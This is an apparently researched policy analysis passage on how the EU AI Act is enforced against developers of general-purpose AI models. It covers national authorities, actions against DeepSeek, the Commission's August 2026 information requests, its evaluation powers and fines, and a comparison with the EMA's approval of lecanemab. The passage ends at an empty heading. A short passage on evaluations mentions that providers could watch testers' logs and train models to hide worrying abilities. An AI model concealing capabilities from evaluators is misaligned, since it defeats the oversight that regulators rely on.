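Article 70 requires each member state to have at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that certify high-risk systems. One market surveillance authority must also serve as the single point of contact. Member states had to designate these authorities by 2 August 2025.

By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of a contact point, 高 reports, citing a briefing by the European Parliament's think tank. No newer official count appears to be public as of the end of November 2026. The figure may understate how prepared the countries were, because a government can choose its authorities before it notifies a contact point. By November, member states were sharing their experience of market surveillance at the Board, so at least some authorities were working. But the Parliament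 and the Council gave delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

A national authority can send the AI Office a formal request under Article 75(2a) only through its country's contact point, so without one the four-month period can't start. The AI Office's own work on models doesn't depend on these authorities, and a company's notification reaches the Commission whether or not its home country has appointed anyone.

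### What Italy and Berlin did about DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025, before the AI Act's rules on models applied. But national data protection authorities already had powers under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

On 28 January, Italy's authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind the app what personal data they collected, why, whether they stored it in China, and what kind of data they had used to train the AI. The companies replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The Garante considered this wholly insufficient. On 30 January, it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation.

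The order was based on the companies' failure to account for their use of personal data and made no findings about what the model could do. The question about training data was the most relevant to designation, because the Annex XIII criteria include the quality and size of that data, but the companies didn't give a useful answer. Even a full answer would probably have covered the sources of personal data, not the number of tokens or the computing power.

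Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, focused on DeepSeek's transfers of user data to China. In May 2025, she asked the company to stop the transfers, meet the legal conditions for them or withdraw its apps from German app stores. It did none of these, so on 27 June she reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. She found that DeepSeek hadn't shown that German users' data received protection in China equivalent to that in the EU.

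Using the app stores was a clever way to act against a company with no office in the EU, because Apple and Google have large businesses there. But the two companies only had to examine the report and make their own decision. Kamp's finding was also about the service and where it sent data, so it would have been the same if the app had used a much weaker model, and it would not have applied to DeepSeek-V3 running on a server in Berlin.

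Neither measure could remove V3 from the market, because people could still download it or use it through another company. The two authorities also did not need to know that the model's training compute was about a third of the AI Act's threshold.

Data protection authorities could still supply evidence for a designation. They can ask how many people in their country use a service, and the number of registered users is one of the Annex XIII criteria. The Commission would have to add up figures from several countries and work out which model each user had reached. A successful order against an app would also reduce the reach the Commission was trying to prove.

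If DeepSeek released the same app today, the Garante and the Berlin commissioner could take the same steps under the GDPR. National market surveillance authorities couldn't investigate the app under the AI Act, because DeepSeek makes both the model and the app. They would have to ask the AI Office to do so.

### One finding for 27 countries

The DeepSeek cases suggest how national classification might work. DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU, so no single data protection authority took the lead and each could act in its own territory. Italy's authority restricted the processing of data within two days of its first questions, while Berlin's contacted the app stores five months later. Such differences are untidy but tolerable for a chatbot's privacy practices. They would be worse for classifying systemic-risk models, because a provider might have to run the Article 55 evaluations for one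 country while another considered its model harmless.

A single EU-wide classification also makes sense because expertise is scarce. Few member states could check a compute estimate or test whether a model can break into a well-protected network. A small country can rely on the same classification as Germany without hiring specialists to do this work.

This puts the countries that do have the expertise at a disadvantage. France set up a national institute for evaluating AI in 2025, and Germany has the Federal Office for Information Security. If the German office tested a model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, and found that it could attack hospital networks, it could inform the German market surveillance authority, Germany's representative on the AI Board or members of the scientific panel. Any of them could pass the results on, but the Commission could decide not to designate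 the model without explaining why. National agencies have a much stronger role in approving medicines, where they act as assessors.

A member state could sue the Commission for failing to designate a model as having systemic risk, but it would struggle to win because Article 52 provides only that the Commission "may" do so. The main danger of centralizing this power is therefore that the AI Office overlooks a model or wrongly decides not to act, since no other authority can correct that mistake under the AI Act.

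Giving the AI Board a vote on each model would be a poor remedy. Its members represent governments, and the Act doesn't require them to consult their technical institutes. With one vote per country, countries that hadn't tested the model could outvote those that had. A government might also vote to protect a national company, as France could be tempted to do for Mistral.

A duty to answer national authorities would fit the system better. The Digital Omnibus already requires the AI Office to respond within four months when a national authority suspects a breach by a chatbot the Office supervises. Legislators could extend this duty to evidence about models and let national institutes submit test results directly. A shorter limit would make sense for models, since a company may soon replace them. The Commission would still make a single decision for the whole EU, but it would have to tell the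 German office why it disagreed with that office's tests.

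## The August 2026 information requests and developers outside the EU

Evidence about a dangerous model may come from Berlin or from the scientific panel, but the model's developer will usually be outside the EU. Most of the dozen or so developers in Epoch AI's count of models above 10^25 FLOP are American or Chinese. The Commission first used its formal powers over these companies in late August 2026, when it sent information requests to more than 30 firms.

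### When a foreign developer comes under the Act

Under Article 2(1)(a), the AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, regardless of where they are based, where they trained the model or where its servers are. Recital 97 gives software libraries, programming interfaces, direct downloads and physical copies as examples of how a model can reach the market. The Commission's guidelines add cloud services, chatbots and mobile apps.

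Suppose a company in Singapore has trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Whether it has the duties of a systemic-risk provider depends on what it does next:

| What the company does | On the EU market? | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Sells access through a programming interface to customers in the EU | Yes | The company |
| Publishes the parameters on a website that people in the EU can use | Yes, if it does so as part of a business | The company |
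| Licenses the model to an American firm, which builds it into an app sold in the EU | Yes | The company, unless it has clearly excluded the EU |
| Sells it only in Asia | No | Nobody |
| Uses it only in its own offices | Usually no | Usually nobody |

The third case is the hardest. Under the guidelines, the developer is the provider unless it has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including the use of its model in products meant for the EU. If the American firm ignores such an exclusion, it becomes the provider and would have to notify the Commission of the model and evaluate it under Article 55, even though it didn't train the model. A small app maker would probably switch to another model.

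Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, partly excludes the EU. It gives people who live in the EU and companies based there no right to use the multimodal models, which process images as well as text, but it allows people in the EU to use products that others have built with them. A firm in Texas could offer a Llama 4 app in Paris, and on the Commission's reading Meta would probably still be the model's provider. If so, Meta has until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

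### A representative in the EU

Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, in writing, before placing a model on the market there. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties, keeps the documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If it thinks the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

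An authorised representative gives the AI Office a contact and a second party with a reason to check the provider's documents. Article 101 allows fines on model providers but doesn't mention their representatives, so having a representative gives the Commission little to seize. The representative also knows only what the provider tells it. If a provider understated its training compute, the representative would probably pass on the wrong figure in good faith.

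### Models that anyone can download

Many Chinese developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone can download and run them. These "open-weight" models are on the EU market even though they are free. A truly open licence exempts the provider from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative. The provider must still publish a training summary, according to the European Commission's notice on these summaries. None of these exemptions apply to models with systemic risk, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

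Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't count as open if it forbids commercial use or requires companies with very many users to get separate permission. Meta's licence requires that permission above 700 million monthly users, so Llama wouldn't qualify even if it were below the compute threshold.

### What stays out of reach

The Act does not cover a model that a company trains abroad and never offers in the EU, however capable the model is, unless the company's in-house use of it counts as placing it on the market.

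A company that blocks users in the EU and says so in its terms is probably outside the Act too, even if a few people get around the block with a VPN. Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to some AI systems abroad when people in the EU use their output. For example, a consultancy in Boston that uses such a system to write a report for a client in Madrid may have duties. But that rule covers systems, so it doesn't give the developer of the underlying model any Article 55 duties.

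A laboratory that builds a model only for its own country's armed forces does not place it on the EU market either. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, including those of EU governments. The AI Office therefore could not regulate some of the most dangerous uses of AI even if every company obeyed it.

### What the Commission asked for in August

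Enforcement was meant to start gradually. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office had already held technical dialogues with providers for a year. It prefers these dialogues but may use its formal powers where they aren't enough. In March 2026, one of its officials complained that the larger providers were hesitant to share information, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*. Some smaller providers had been more forthcoming.

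The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. This date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose law firm represents providers of these models. Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that companies in the US, Europe and Asia already had them. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Henna Virkkunen published on the weekend of 29 and 30 August. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September without saying which day it sent them, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report in The Star.

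Sources also disagree about how many companies received questions on each subject. Mondaq reports that more than 30 received questions about copyright alone. But Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, quoted in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, gave "more than 30" as the total for copyright and safety together. Virkkunen later gave figures consistent with that total, about 10 firms for safety and about 20 for copyright, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

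- **Safety:** The AI Office asked the firms with the most advanced models how they protect them, how independent outsiders test them and how the firms monitor their use after release. It enclosed guidance on how outside evaluations should work. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55.
- **Copyright:** The second group had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal dialogues. The AI Office asked them for the summaries and for an account of how they comply with copyright law.

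There is no public list of providers in the class, so the safety group is the best clue to its size. The group has about 10 firms, which is close to Epoch AI's figure of a dozen developers. The class could be slightly larger, because the Commission may not have written to every provider in it.

The Commission at first refused to name any recipients. In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among them, according to the dpa report *KI-Angriffe* (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026). She didn't name the Chinese firms or say which questions they had received. If they were all in the copyright group, their inclusion is little indication of whether the Commission regards their models as systemic-risk models.

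The deadline for answering doesn't appear to be public. Arab48 reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing the answers, so the companies probably had less than seven weeks to respond. In November, Virkkunen said that the companies had responded and that the AI Office was analysing their answers (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). By then the office had also sent OpenAI and Anthropic separate questions about their incidents.

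### From a request to a ban

The requests carried the title "Simple request for information", which makes them sound optional. For AI systems, as Mondaq explains, a company can indeed ignore a simple request without penalty. But Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request. The Commission's powers over models then escalate in four steps:

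1. **Request.** The Commission asks for documents and any further information that it needs to check compliance.
2. **Evaluation.** The AI Office can test the model itself under Article 92, for example if the answers aren't enough.
3. **Measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Fine.** Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently broken the rules, refused information or access, or failed to carry out a measure.

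The Commission doesn't have to take all of these steps in order. Article 93 requires an evaluation, and a "serious and substantiated concern", only before the Commission asks a provider to reduce a systemic risk. It doesn't state the same condition for a restriction, withdrawal or recall, though a court would surely expect good evidence for such a drastic measure. The Commission can also start a dialogue with the provider before asking for a measure, and can legally bind the provider to any promises it offers.

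The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), adopted in July, sets out the details of an evaluation. The Commission can demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have, including access to the model's parameters and the infrastructure it runs on, if this is proportionate to the test's purpose. It can also require the provider to turn off any logging that would show what the testers are doing. Otherwise the provider could see which abilities worried them and train the model to hide those abilities.

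The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the tests. When it judges their independence, it considers any contracts they had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert, but only the Commission can end the appointment. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel without an open call.

The Commission also needs somewhere to run such tests. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a spokesman said in September that the Commission was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the advocacy group Pour Demain, which considered the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Running a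 few difficult evaluations at once could easily occupy the whole team.

### Interim measures

Under the July regulation, in urgent cases such as imminent serious harm to health or a threat to security, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. This power could matter more than the four steps. The Commission needs only prima facie evidence of a breach, meaning evidence that looks sufficient at first sight. The measures named in the regulation include preventing a model from becoming available on the market.

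This power is the closest the EU comes to being able to stop a release. The Commission might have used it if OpenAI's model report for GPT-6 Astra had arrived two weeks early and shown that the safeguards didn't work. But the report could arrive on the day of release, so the Commission would have had to learn about the problem from another source.

A company might also argue that the Commission has no power to order interim measures. Articles 91 to 93 and Article 101 don't mention them, and an implementing regulation is supposed to fill in the details of a law, not add powers. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, has its own article on interim measures. The Commission could reply that the power only speeds up what Article 93 already allows. No public case has tested either argument.

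Virkkunen told dpa that claims about dangerous AI might be marketing, but that companies shouldn't put systems they call very dangerous on the market. OpenAI described Astra in roughly those terms and released it, and the Commission doesn't appear to have taken any measure against the model.

### Fines

The maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure applies when turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million, while a start-up with €50 million could in theory owe 30% of its turnover.

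Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the 7% maximum given in some press reports is for practices that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring. Applying it to the company with €10 billion in turnover would put the maximum fine at €700 million, more than double the correct amount.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, much longer than most models stay on sale, so a provider can't escape a fine by replacing the model. The Commission can enforce a fine against property in the EU, but courts in other countries don't normally collect fines for foreign governments. A developer with no office, bank account or paying customers in the EU could refuse to pay, much as the companies behind DeepSeek's app told the Italian regulator that European law didn't apply to them.

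The Commission would then have to rely on other companies. European companies that build on the model would want to avoid a supplier in open conflict with the regulator, and large cloud firms would probably stop hosting a model that the Commission had told its provider to withdraw. Anyone who already had the model's parameters could still use it.

### The provider's rights

Before the Commission requests a measure under Article 93, it normally has to give the provider at least ten working days to respond, though it can skip this step in an emergency. Article 94 takes this right to respond from the EU's general rules on product safety checks.

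Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send its preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to reply. The reply has a length limit, and the Commission can ignore anything that arrives late. The provider can see the documents cited in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file without deletions, but they may not share it with the provider.

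Nobody on the provider's side has a right to see the Commission's internal papers or correspondence from the AI Board and the scientific panel. If a panel alert started the case, the provider might never read it, even though the Commission could use the facts in it to prove a breach. This may let the panel's members write more frankly, but it gives the provider less chance to correct their mistakes.

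The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. This gives the judges more freedom than they have over a classification.

As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have announced an evaluation, a measure or a fine under these provisions. The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarised urges the Commission to go through every enforcement step, up to removing models from the market.

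### How companies and governments have responded

Most large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the Code of Practice in the summer of 2025. No Chinese company was among the first signatories.

Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and criticised the other chapters as harmful to innovation. Both companies must still obey the Act, and must show by other means that they meet the obligations covered by the chapters they didn't sign. The Commission warns in its guidelines that companies in this position may receive more requests for information and access. It isn't public whether Meta or xAI received one in August 2026.

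Companies have also delayed or withheld products in Europe. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, about four months after the US and Britain, because the Irish data protection authority objected. Meta withheld the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 in 2024 and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. Both cases came before the rules on general-purpose models applied, and both mainly concerned disputes over personal data. There doesn't seem to be a public case of a company keeping a model out of the EU because of Article 55, and OpenAI released Astra there without apparent delay.

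The American government has objected to the EU's approach in general. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. In April, the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code. In August, President Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American companies.

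The Digital Omnibus left the duties of systemic-risk providers unchanged. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, etailment reports, so it is evidently still willing to fine an American company. But a fine under the AI Act could bring new tariff threats, and it would be surprising if officials didn't consider that when they chose their first case.

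The Chinese response is harder to follow. Virkkunen's remark that the companies had answered may include the Chinese ones, but she didn't say so.

### Do companies adopt the EU's rules worldwide?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for companies choosing to follow EU rules everywhere. Companies do this when the EU market is too valuable to leave and making separate versions of a product for different markets would cost more than making a single version that follows EU rules. If the effect applied to AI models, the EU could influence what companies do in countries where it has no power.

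The argument is strongest for the duties that concern the model itself. A company trains a model once, at great expense, and sells the same model everywhere. If it tests whether the model can help with biological weapons because of Article 55, customers in Brazil benefit too. OpenAI wrote a single framework to satisfy both EU and Californian law, and its limits on Astra's hacking features are the same in every country. xAI's decision to accept the safety chapter and reject the other two also fits, since copyright duties are the ones it would least want to extend to the rest of the world.

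OpenAI and Anthropic had both published safety policies by the end of 2023, before the Act was law, and might have tested their models in much the same way without it. American state laws also put pressure on them, so it is difficult to attribute any particular test to the Act.

Other duties are easy to limit to Europe. A provider sends its model report and incident reports only to the AI Office. Meta's licence shows that a company can exclude European users with one sentence, at least on paper. The copyright requests are also evidence against the argument, because about 20 companies hadn't published a training summary a year after the duty began. Some of them may have older models with more time to comply, but the others weren't following the EU's rule even in the EU.

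The first measure under Article 93 would provide better evidence. If the Commission required a company to add a safeguard and the company added it in every country, the requirement would clearly be the cause. The company could also add it only for European users, which is fairly easy to do with software.

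## The European Medicines Agency: a drug approval that passed through every layer

A provider can release a systemic-risk model in the EU without prior approval, but a company with a new medicine usually has to wait more than a year while experts examine its evidence, governments comment and the Commission decides. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), an EU body in Amsterdam, runs the scientific part of this procedure.

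The Alzheimer's drug lecanemab went through every stage of the approval process, including two that few medicines reach. The experts first rejected it, then changed their minds, and the member states twice failed to agree.

### The centralised procedure

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004) creates a "centralised" procedure, which ends in a single decision for the whole EU. The procedure is mandatory for medicines made by biotechnology and for new drugs for cancer, HIV or neurodegenerative diseases. Companies can choose it for other medicines that contain a new active substance or are significantly innovative.

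1. The company applies to EMA, pays a fee and submits its evidence, including manufacturing data, laboratory tests and trials in patients.
2. EMA's Committee for Medicinal Products for Human Use (CHMP) appoints one of its members as lead assessor, or rapporteur, and usually a second as co-rapporteur. Their teams write separate reports, drawing on the staff of national medicines agencies.
3. Other members and peer reviewers comment on both reports. By day 120, the committee sends the company a list of questions, and the clock stops while the company answers, usually for three months.
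4. By day 180, the committee has reviewed the answers and usually sends a second list. The clock stops again, usually for a month.
5. By day 210, the committee recommends approval or refusal.
6. A company that disagrees has 15 days to ask for a re-examination and 60 days to explain its grounds. Two new lead assessors take over, and the committee has 60 days to reach a final opinion.
7. EMA sends the opinion to the Commission within 15 days, and the Commission has another 15 to draft a decision. The member states normally have 22 days to comment through a body called the Standing Committee. The Commission decides within 15 days of that committee's opinion.

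According to EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*, the assessment usually takes about a year, including the pauses. If everyone uses all the time they are allowed, the last step adds 67 days.

Each member state appoints one member of the CHMP, and the committee can appoint up to five more for their expertise. The members represent their national agencies, but governments may not give them instructions that conflict with their scientific work. The committee can have an official laboratory test the product and can order unannounced factory inspections.

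The burden of proof is on the company, so the Commission has to refuse a medicine if the applicant "has not properly or sufficiently demonstrated" its quality, safety or efficacy, even if nobody has shown that it is harmful. If the Commission departs from the committee's opinion, it must attach a detailed explanation. If a member state raises an important scientific question that EMA hasn't addressed, the application goes back to the agency.

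### What the new medicines law changes

The European Parliament adopted a reform of EU medicines law on 25 November 2026. The law firm Loyens & Loeff's summary, *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026), explains that a new regulation will replace Regulation 726/2004. The new regulation enters into force on 23 December, but most of it applies only from December 2028, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica*.

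The time limit for the scientific assessment falls from 210 to 180 active days. EMA will have two scientific committees for human medicines instead of five: the CHMP and the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, which monitors side effects. Authorisations currently last five years, after which the company has to apply for renewal. They will last indefinitely by default, according to an EMA statement reprinted in Debrecen Sun's *EMA welcomes political agreement on new EU pharmaceutical legislation* (2025).

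These changes make the procedure somewhat faster but don't appear to alter its basic order. The 180 days still exclude the time a company takes to answer questions.

One new element that would be interesting for AI is the "regulatory sandbox", which the Commission will be able to set up at EMA's suggestion. In a sandbox, authorities supervise a trial of adapted rules for medicines that companies can't develop under the normal ones. The sandbox provisions apply from 23 December.

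### Why the committee first rejected lecanemab

Lecanemab is an antibody that attaches to amyloid beta, a substance that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and reduces those plaques. Patients get it by infusion every two weeks. The Japanese company Eisai developed it with the American company Biogen and sells it as Leqembi.

Eisai applied to EMA in January 2023. The same month, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the drug accelerated approval because it reduced plaques. The FDA gave full approval in July 2023, based on Eisai's main trial.

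In that trial, 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's received either lecanemab or a placebo (EMA, 2024). Doctors rated their symptoms on a scale from 0 to 18, where higher is worse. After 18 months, the average score had risen by 1.21 points with lecanemab and 1.66 with placebo. The drug therefore slowed the decline by 27%, but the difference was less than half a point.

The main danger was a side effect called ARIA, which is swelling (ARIA-E) or small bleeds (ARIA-H) in the brain. Most cases caused no symptoms, but some were serious. The risk was higher for people with the gene variant ApoE4, especially those with two copies.

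On 25 July 2024, the CHMP recommended refusing Leqembi because it didn't think the drug's small benefit outweighed the risk. BioCentury's *Leqembi marks fifth disagreement between FDA and CHMP on neurology medicines* (2024) counted Leqembi as the fifth drug for a neurodegenerative disease in several years that the FDA had approved and the CHMP had rejected.

### The re-examination

A re-examination can use only the data that existed when the committee gave its first opinion, so Eisai couldn't run another trial. Instead, it asked for approval in a smaller group of patients and reanalysed the trial without the 274 people who had two copies of ApoE4.

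| After 18 months | All patients (1,795) | One or no copy of ApoE4 (1,521) |
|---|---|---|
| Decline with lecanemab | 1.21 points | 1.22 points |
| Decline with placebo | 1.66 points | 1.75 points |
| Difference | 0.45 points | 0.53 points |
| Swelling (ARIA-E) with lecanemab | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| Small bleeds (ARIA-H) with lecanemab | 16.9% | 12.9% |

The benefit hardly changed, but the risk fell considerably. If the trial split each genetic group evenly between drug and placebo, about a third of treated patients with two copies had swelling, and excluding 15% of participants would have removed about 40% of the swelling cases. Among the remaining participants, 1.3% of those on placebo had swelling and 6.8% had small bleeds, so the drug did not cause all of the remaining cases.

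On 14 November 2024, the CHMP recommended approval for people with one or no copy of the gene variant. It attached several conditions:

- Patients need a brain scan before treatment starts and before the 5th, 7th and 14th doses.
- Eisai supplies the drug only through a controlled access programme, and trains doctors to recognise ARIA.
- Eisai carries out a safety study and sets up an EU-wide registry of patients.

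The same trial led to opposite recommendations within four months. That is a little uncomfortable, but Eisai had narrowed its request, which answered the committee's main objection. The committee also considered submissions from patients, carers and doctors about the need for a treatment. It was still divided and adopted the opinion by majority vote, according to a letter by Alzheimer Europe (2025), an umbrella group of patient associations that was pressing for approval.

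When the committee can't reach consensus, EMA publishes the dissenting members' names and reasons with its assessment report. EMA's *Assessment report Leqembi* (2024) is 342 pages long, and the agency removed only commercially confidential information from it.

### The member states' votes and the decision

In January 2025, the Commission asked the committee whether safety information that had emerged since November required a new opinion, according to BioSpace's *Biogen, Eisai Continue Leqembi’s European Rally as CHMP Reaffirms Positive Opinion*. It also asked whether the safety conditions were worded clearly enough for doctors to apply them correctly. In late February, the committee answered that its opinion could stand. Alzheimer Europe describes the decision as a consensus, so this time the committee was unanimous or nearly so.

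The Commission then put its draft decision to the member states. On 21 March, the Standing Committee did not reach a qualified majority for or against it. A qualified majority needs 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Commission took the matter to the Appeal Committee, where the member states vote again. Alzheimer Europe's *After Appeal Committee “no opinion” on lecanemab* (2025) reports that the result on 7 April was the same. According to Alzheimer Europe, fewer than 10 of more than 3,500 procedures had gone that far.

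The decision therefore returned to the Commission, which authorised lecanemab on 15 April 2025, 27 months after Eisai applied. Authorisation came five months after the committee's opinion, when it usually takes about two.

Governments could have blocked the draft with a qualified majority against it. Their disagreement delayed the decision but didn't prevent it, because the Commission could decide alone once the votes were inconclusive.

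The review has continued since the approval. In February 2026, the committee recommended changing the terms of the authorisation after examining a safety report covering the six months to 5 July 2025, according to EMA's *Scientific conclusions and grounds for the variation* (2026).

### How other countries use EMA's findings

Regulators in nine other places, including Britain, China, Japan and the United States, approved lecanemab before the EU did, according to Alzheimer Europe's *The European Commission refers lecanemab decision to Appeal Committee* (2025). The American approval includes people with two copies of ApoE4 but carries a prominent warning about the risk. Britain approved the drug in August 2024, weeks after EMA first recommended against approval, for the same narrower group as the EU later did.

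Regulators in different countries can disagree about the same trial because each makes its own decision. But many save work by relying on EMA. Britain, Australia and Switzerland let a company submit EMA's assessment in support of its application. The national regulator still decides, but it doesn't have to repeat the whole analysis.

This works partly because regulators agreed on common standards first. Since 1990, the European, American and Japanese authorities have developed shared technical guidelines with the industry, including a common format for applications. Assessors in Canberra and Amsterdam can find the same kind of evidence in the same part of the file.

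EMA can also assess medicines that nobody intends to sell in the EU. Under Article 58 of the EU's 2004 regulation, the committee can give a scientific opinion on such a medicine in cooperation with the World Health Organization (WHO). It examines the evidence as it would for an EU application, but the Commission doesn't take a decision afterwards. Other governments can use the opinion as they see fit.

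A positive opinion can speed up WHO prequalification, a quality and safety check that UN agencies use when they buy medicines for poorer countries. EMA gave its opinion on the dapivirine ring, which protects women against HIV, in July 2020, and the WHO prequalified the ring the same year.

The malaria vaccine Mosquirix took much longer. EMA gave a positive opinion in July 2015, finding that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. The WHO still had to establish whether health services could give children all four doses and whether the vaccine was worth using alongside other measures, so it first wanted pilot programmes, which ran in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi. It recommended wider use in October 2021 and prequalified the vaccine in 2022.

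A foreign government that wanted to rely on the EU's view of an AI model would have much less information. The AI Office doesn't have to publish an assessment when a provider notifies it of a model, and a reader could learn almost nothing about what a model can do from seeing its name on the Commission's list.

### The two procedures step by step

| | New medicine | Systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|
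| Going on sale | After the Commission authorises it | When the provider decides |
| Who has to prove what | The company proves quality, safety and efficacy | The provider assesses its own model, and has to convince the Commission only in a rebuttal |
| Assessors | Lead assessors from national agencies | The AI Office, if it decides to evaluate the model |
| Authority's time limit | 210 active days, then about two months | None for a rebuttal or a designation |
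| Member states | Vote on the draft decision | No formal role in classification |
| If the Commission disagrees with its experts | It has to explain why | It can close an alert without giving reasons |
| Second look | New lead assessors | Only for designations on the Annex XIII criteria, after six months |
| Public record | The assessment, dissents and refusals | A list of models, which doesn't appear to exist yet |

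The difference in publication is larger than the table suggests. If a company withdraws an application for a medicine, it has to tell EMA why, and EMA publishes the reasons along with any assessment report it has already written. But an AI provider's successful rebuttal can stay secret.

EMA also handles disagreements with national bodies more openly. If EMA and a national body have a fundamental scientific conflict, they must either resolve it or publish a joint document setting out the points in dispute. Under a similar rule for AI, if the AI Office disagreed with a national institute's tests of a model, the public would at least learn why.

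The way EMA pays its assessors may be the part of its process most useful for AI. Companies pay a fee to the agency, and the agency pays the assessors or their employers on a fixed scale. The company doesn't choose the assessors, and it owes the fee for applying, whether or not the drug is approved. Under the Code of Practice, an AI provider normally chooses its outside evaluators and pays them directly. The AI Office could instead collect the money and assign the evaluators itself.

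Fees still leave some conflict of interest, because the agency as a whole depends on the industry for much of its income. But no single assessor has to please a client to get the next contract. The rules also bar assessors from having financial interests in the pharmaceutical industry that could affect their impartiality, and require them to declare their interests every year.

The re-examination is also better designed than the AI Act's reassessment. It has new lead assessors, who are less likely to defend their colleagues' mistakes, although the same committee votes again. The Commission handles AI providers' requests for reassessment, and no rule requires it to assign different officials. However, only a reassessment can consider new evidence.

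### What doesn't carry over to AI

Eisai's trial had a control group, a fixed period and a recognised scale for dementia. The committee and the company could disagree about whether 0.45 points mattered, but they did not have to argue about how to measure decline. A company can also ask EMA for advice on trial design to find out in advance what evidence the committee expects.

No AI test has the standing of a drug trial. Companies choose many of their own tests, and the four-benchmark measure proposed for the EU still produces obvious errors. Even a reliable benchmark would measure a model's ability, whereas a drug trial measures what happens to patients. Researchers can give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks with and without a model's help, but they can't run a trial of an actual biological attack.

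Trials are also poor at finding rare harms. Suppose a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000. In a trial with 900 treated patients, the chance of seeing even one case is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^900 ≈ 9%.

Drug regulators accept this because each reaction harms one patient, and they can collect reports after approval, then add a warning or withdraw the drug. With AI, the first case of the worst kind of harm could kill a great many people, so regulators can't rely on learning from it.

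A drug also stays the same, so lecanemab will be the same antibody in 2030. Changes to how Eisai makes or uses it go through a system of "variations". Those with the greatest potential impact need approval first, while the company can make minor ones immediately and report them afterwards. AI providers change their models far more often, and customers change them too, by adding tools or training them further. The variation system could still be a useful pattern. For example, a provider might need approval before unlocking hacking features, but only have to report a change that made answers shorter.

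The procedure for medicines would also be too slow for AI models. The company whose 60-day training run ends on 23 April 2027 wants to release its model in July. If it applied on the day training ended and went through that procedure, with the usual pauses and a full 67 days at the end, it would get its decision around 25 May 2028. EMA's accelerated procedure, which takes 150 days instead of 210, would bring this forward to late March. By then, competitors outside the EU would probably have released several better models. An authority for AI would have to decide in weeks, and it could only do that if it had followed the model through training.

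Finally, a medicine has a defined use, so the committee can compare its benefits and risks for a particular group of patients. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and a regulator can't sensibly weigh its value to a programmer against a small increase in the risk of a pandemic. The regulator would probably have to consider only whether the risk was low enough.

AI developers can also restrict who may use a product, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking features. But the CHMP made controlled access a condition of lecanemab's approval, while OpenAI set its own limits and can loosen them.

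### Proposals to license AI like medicines

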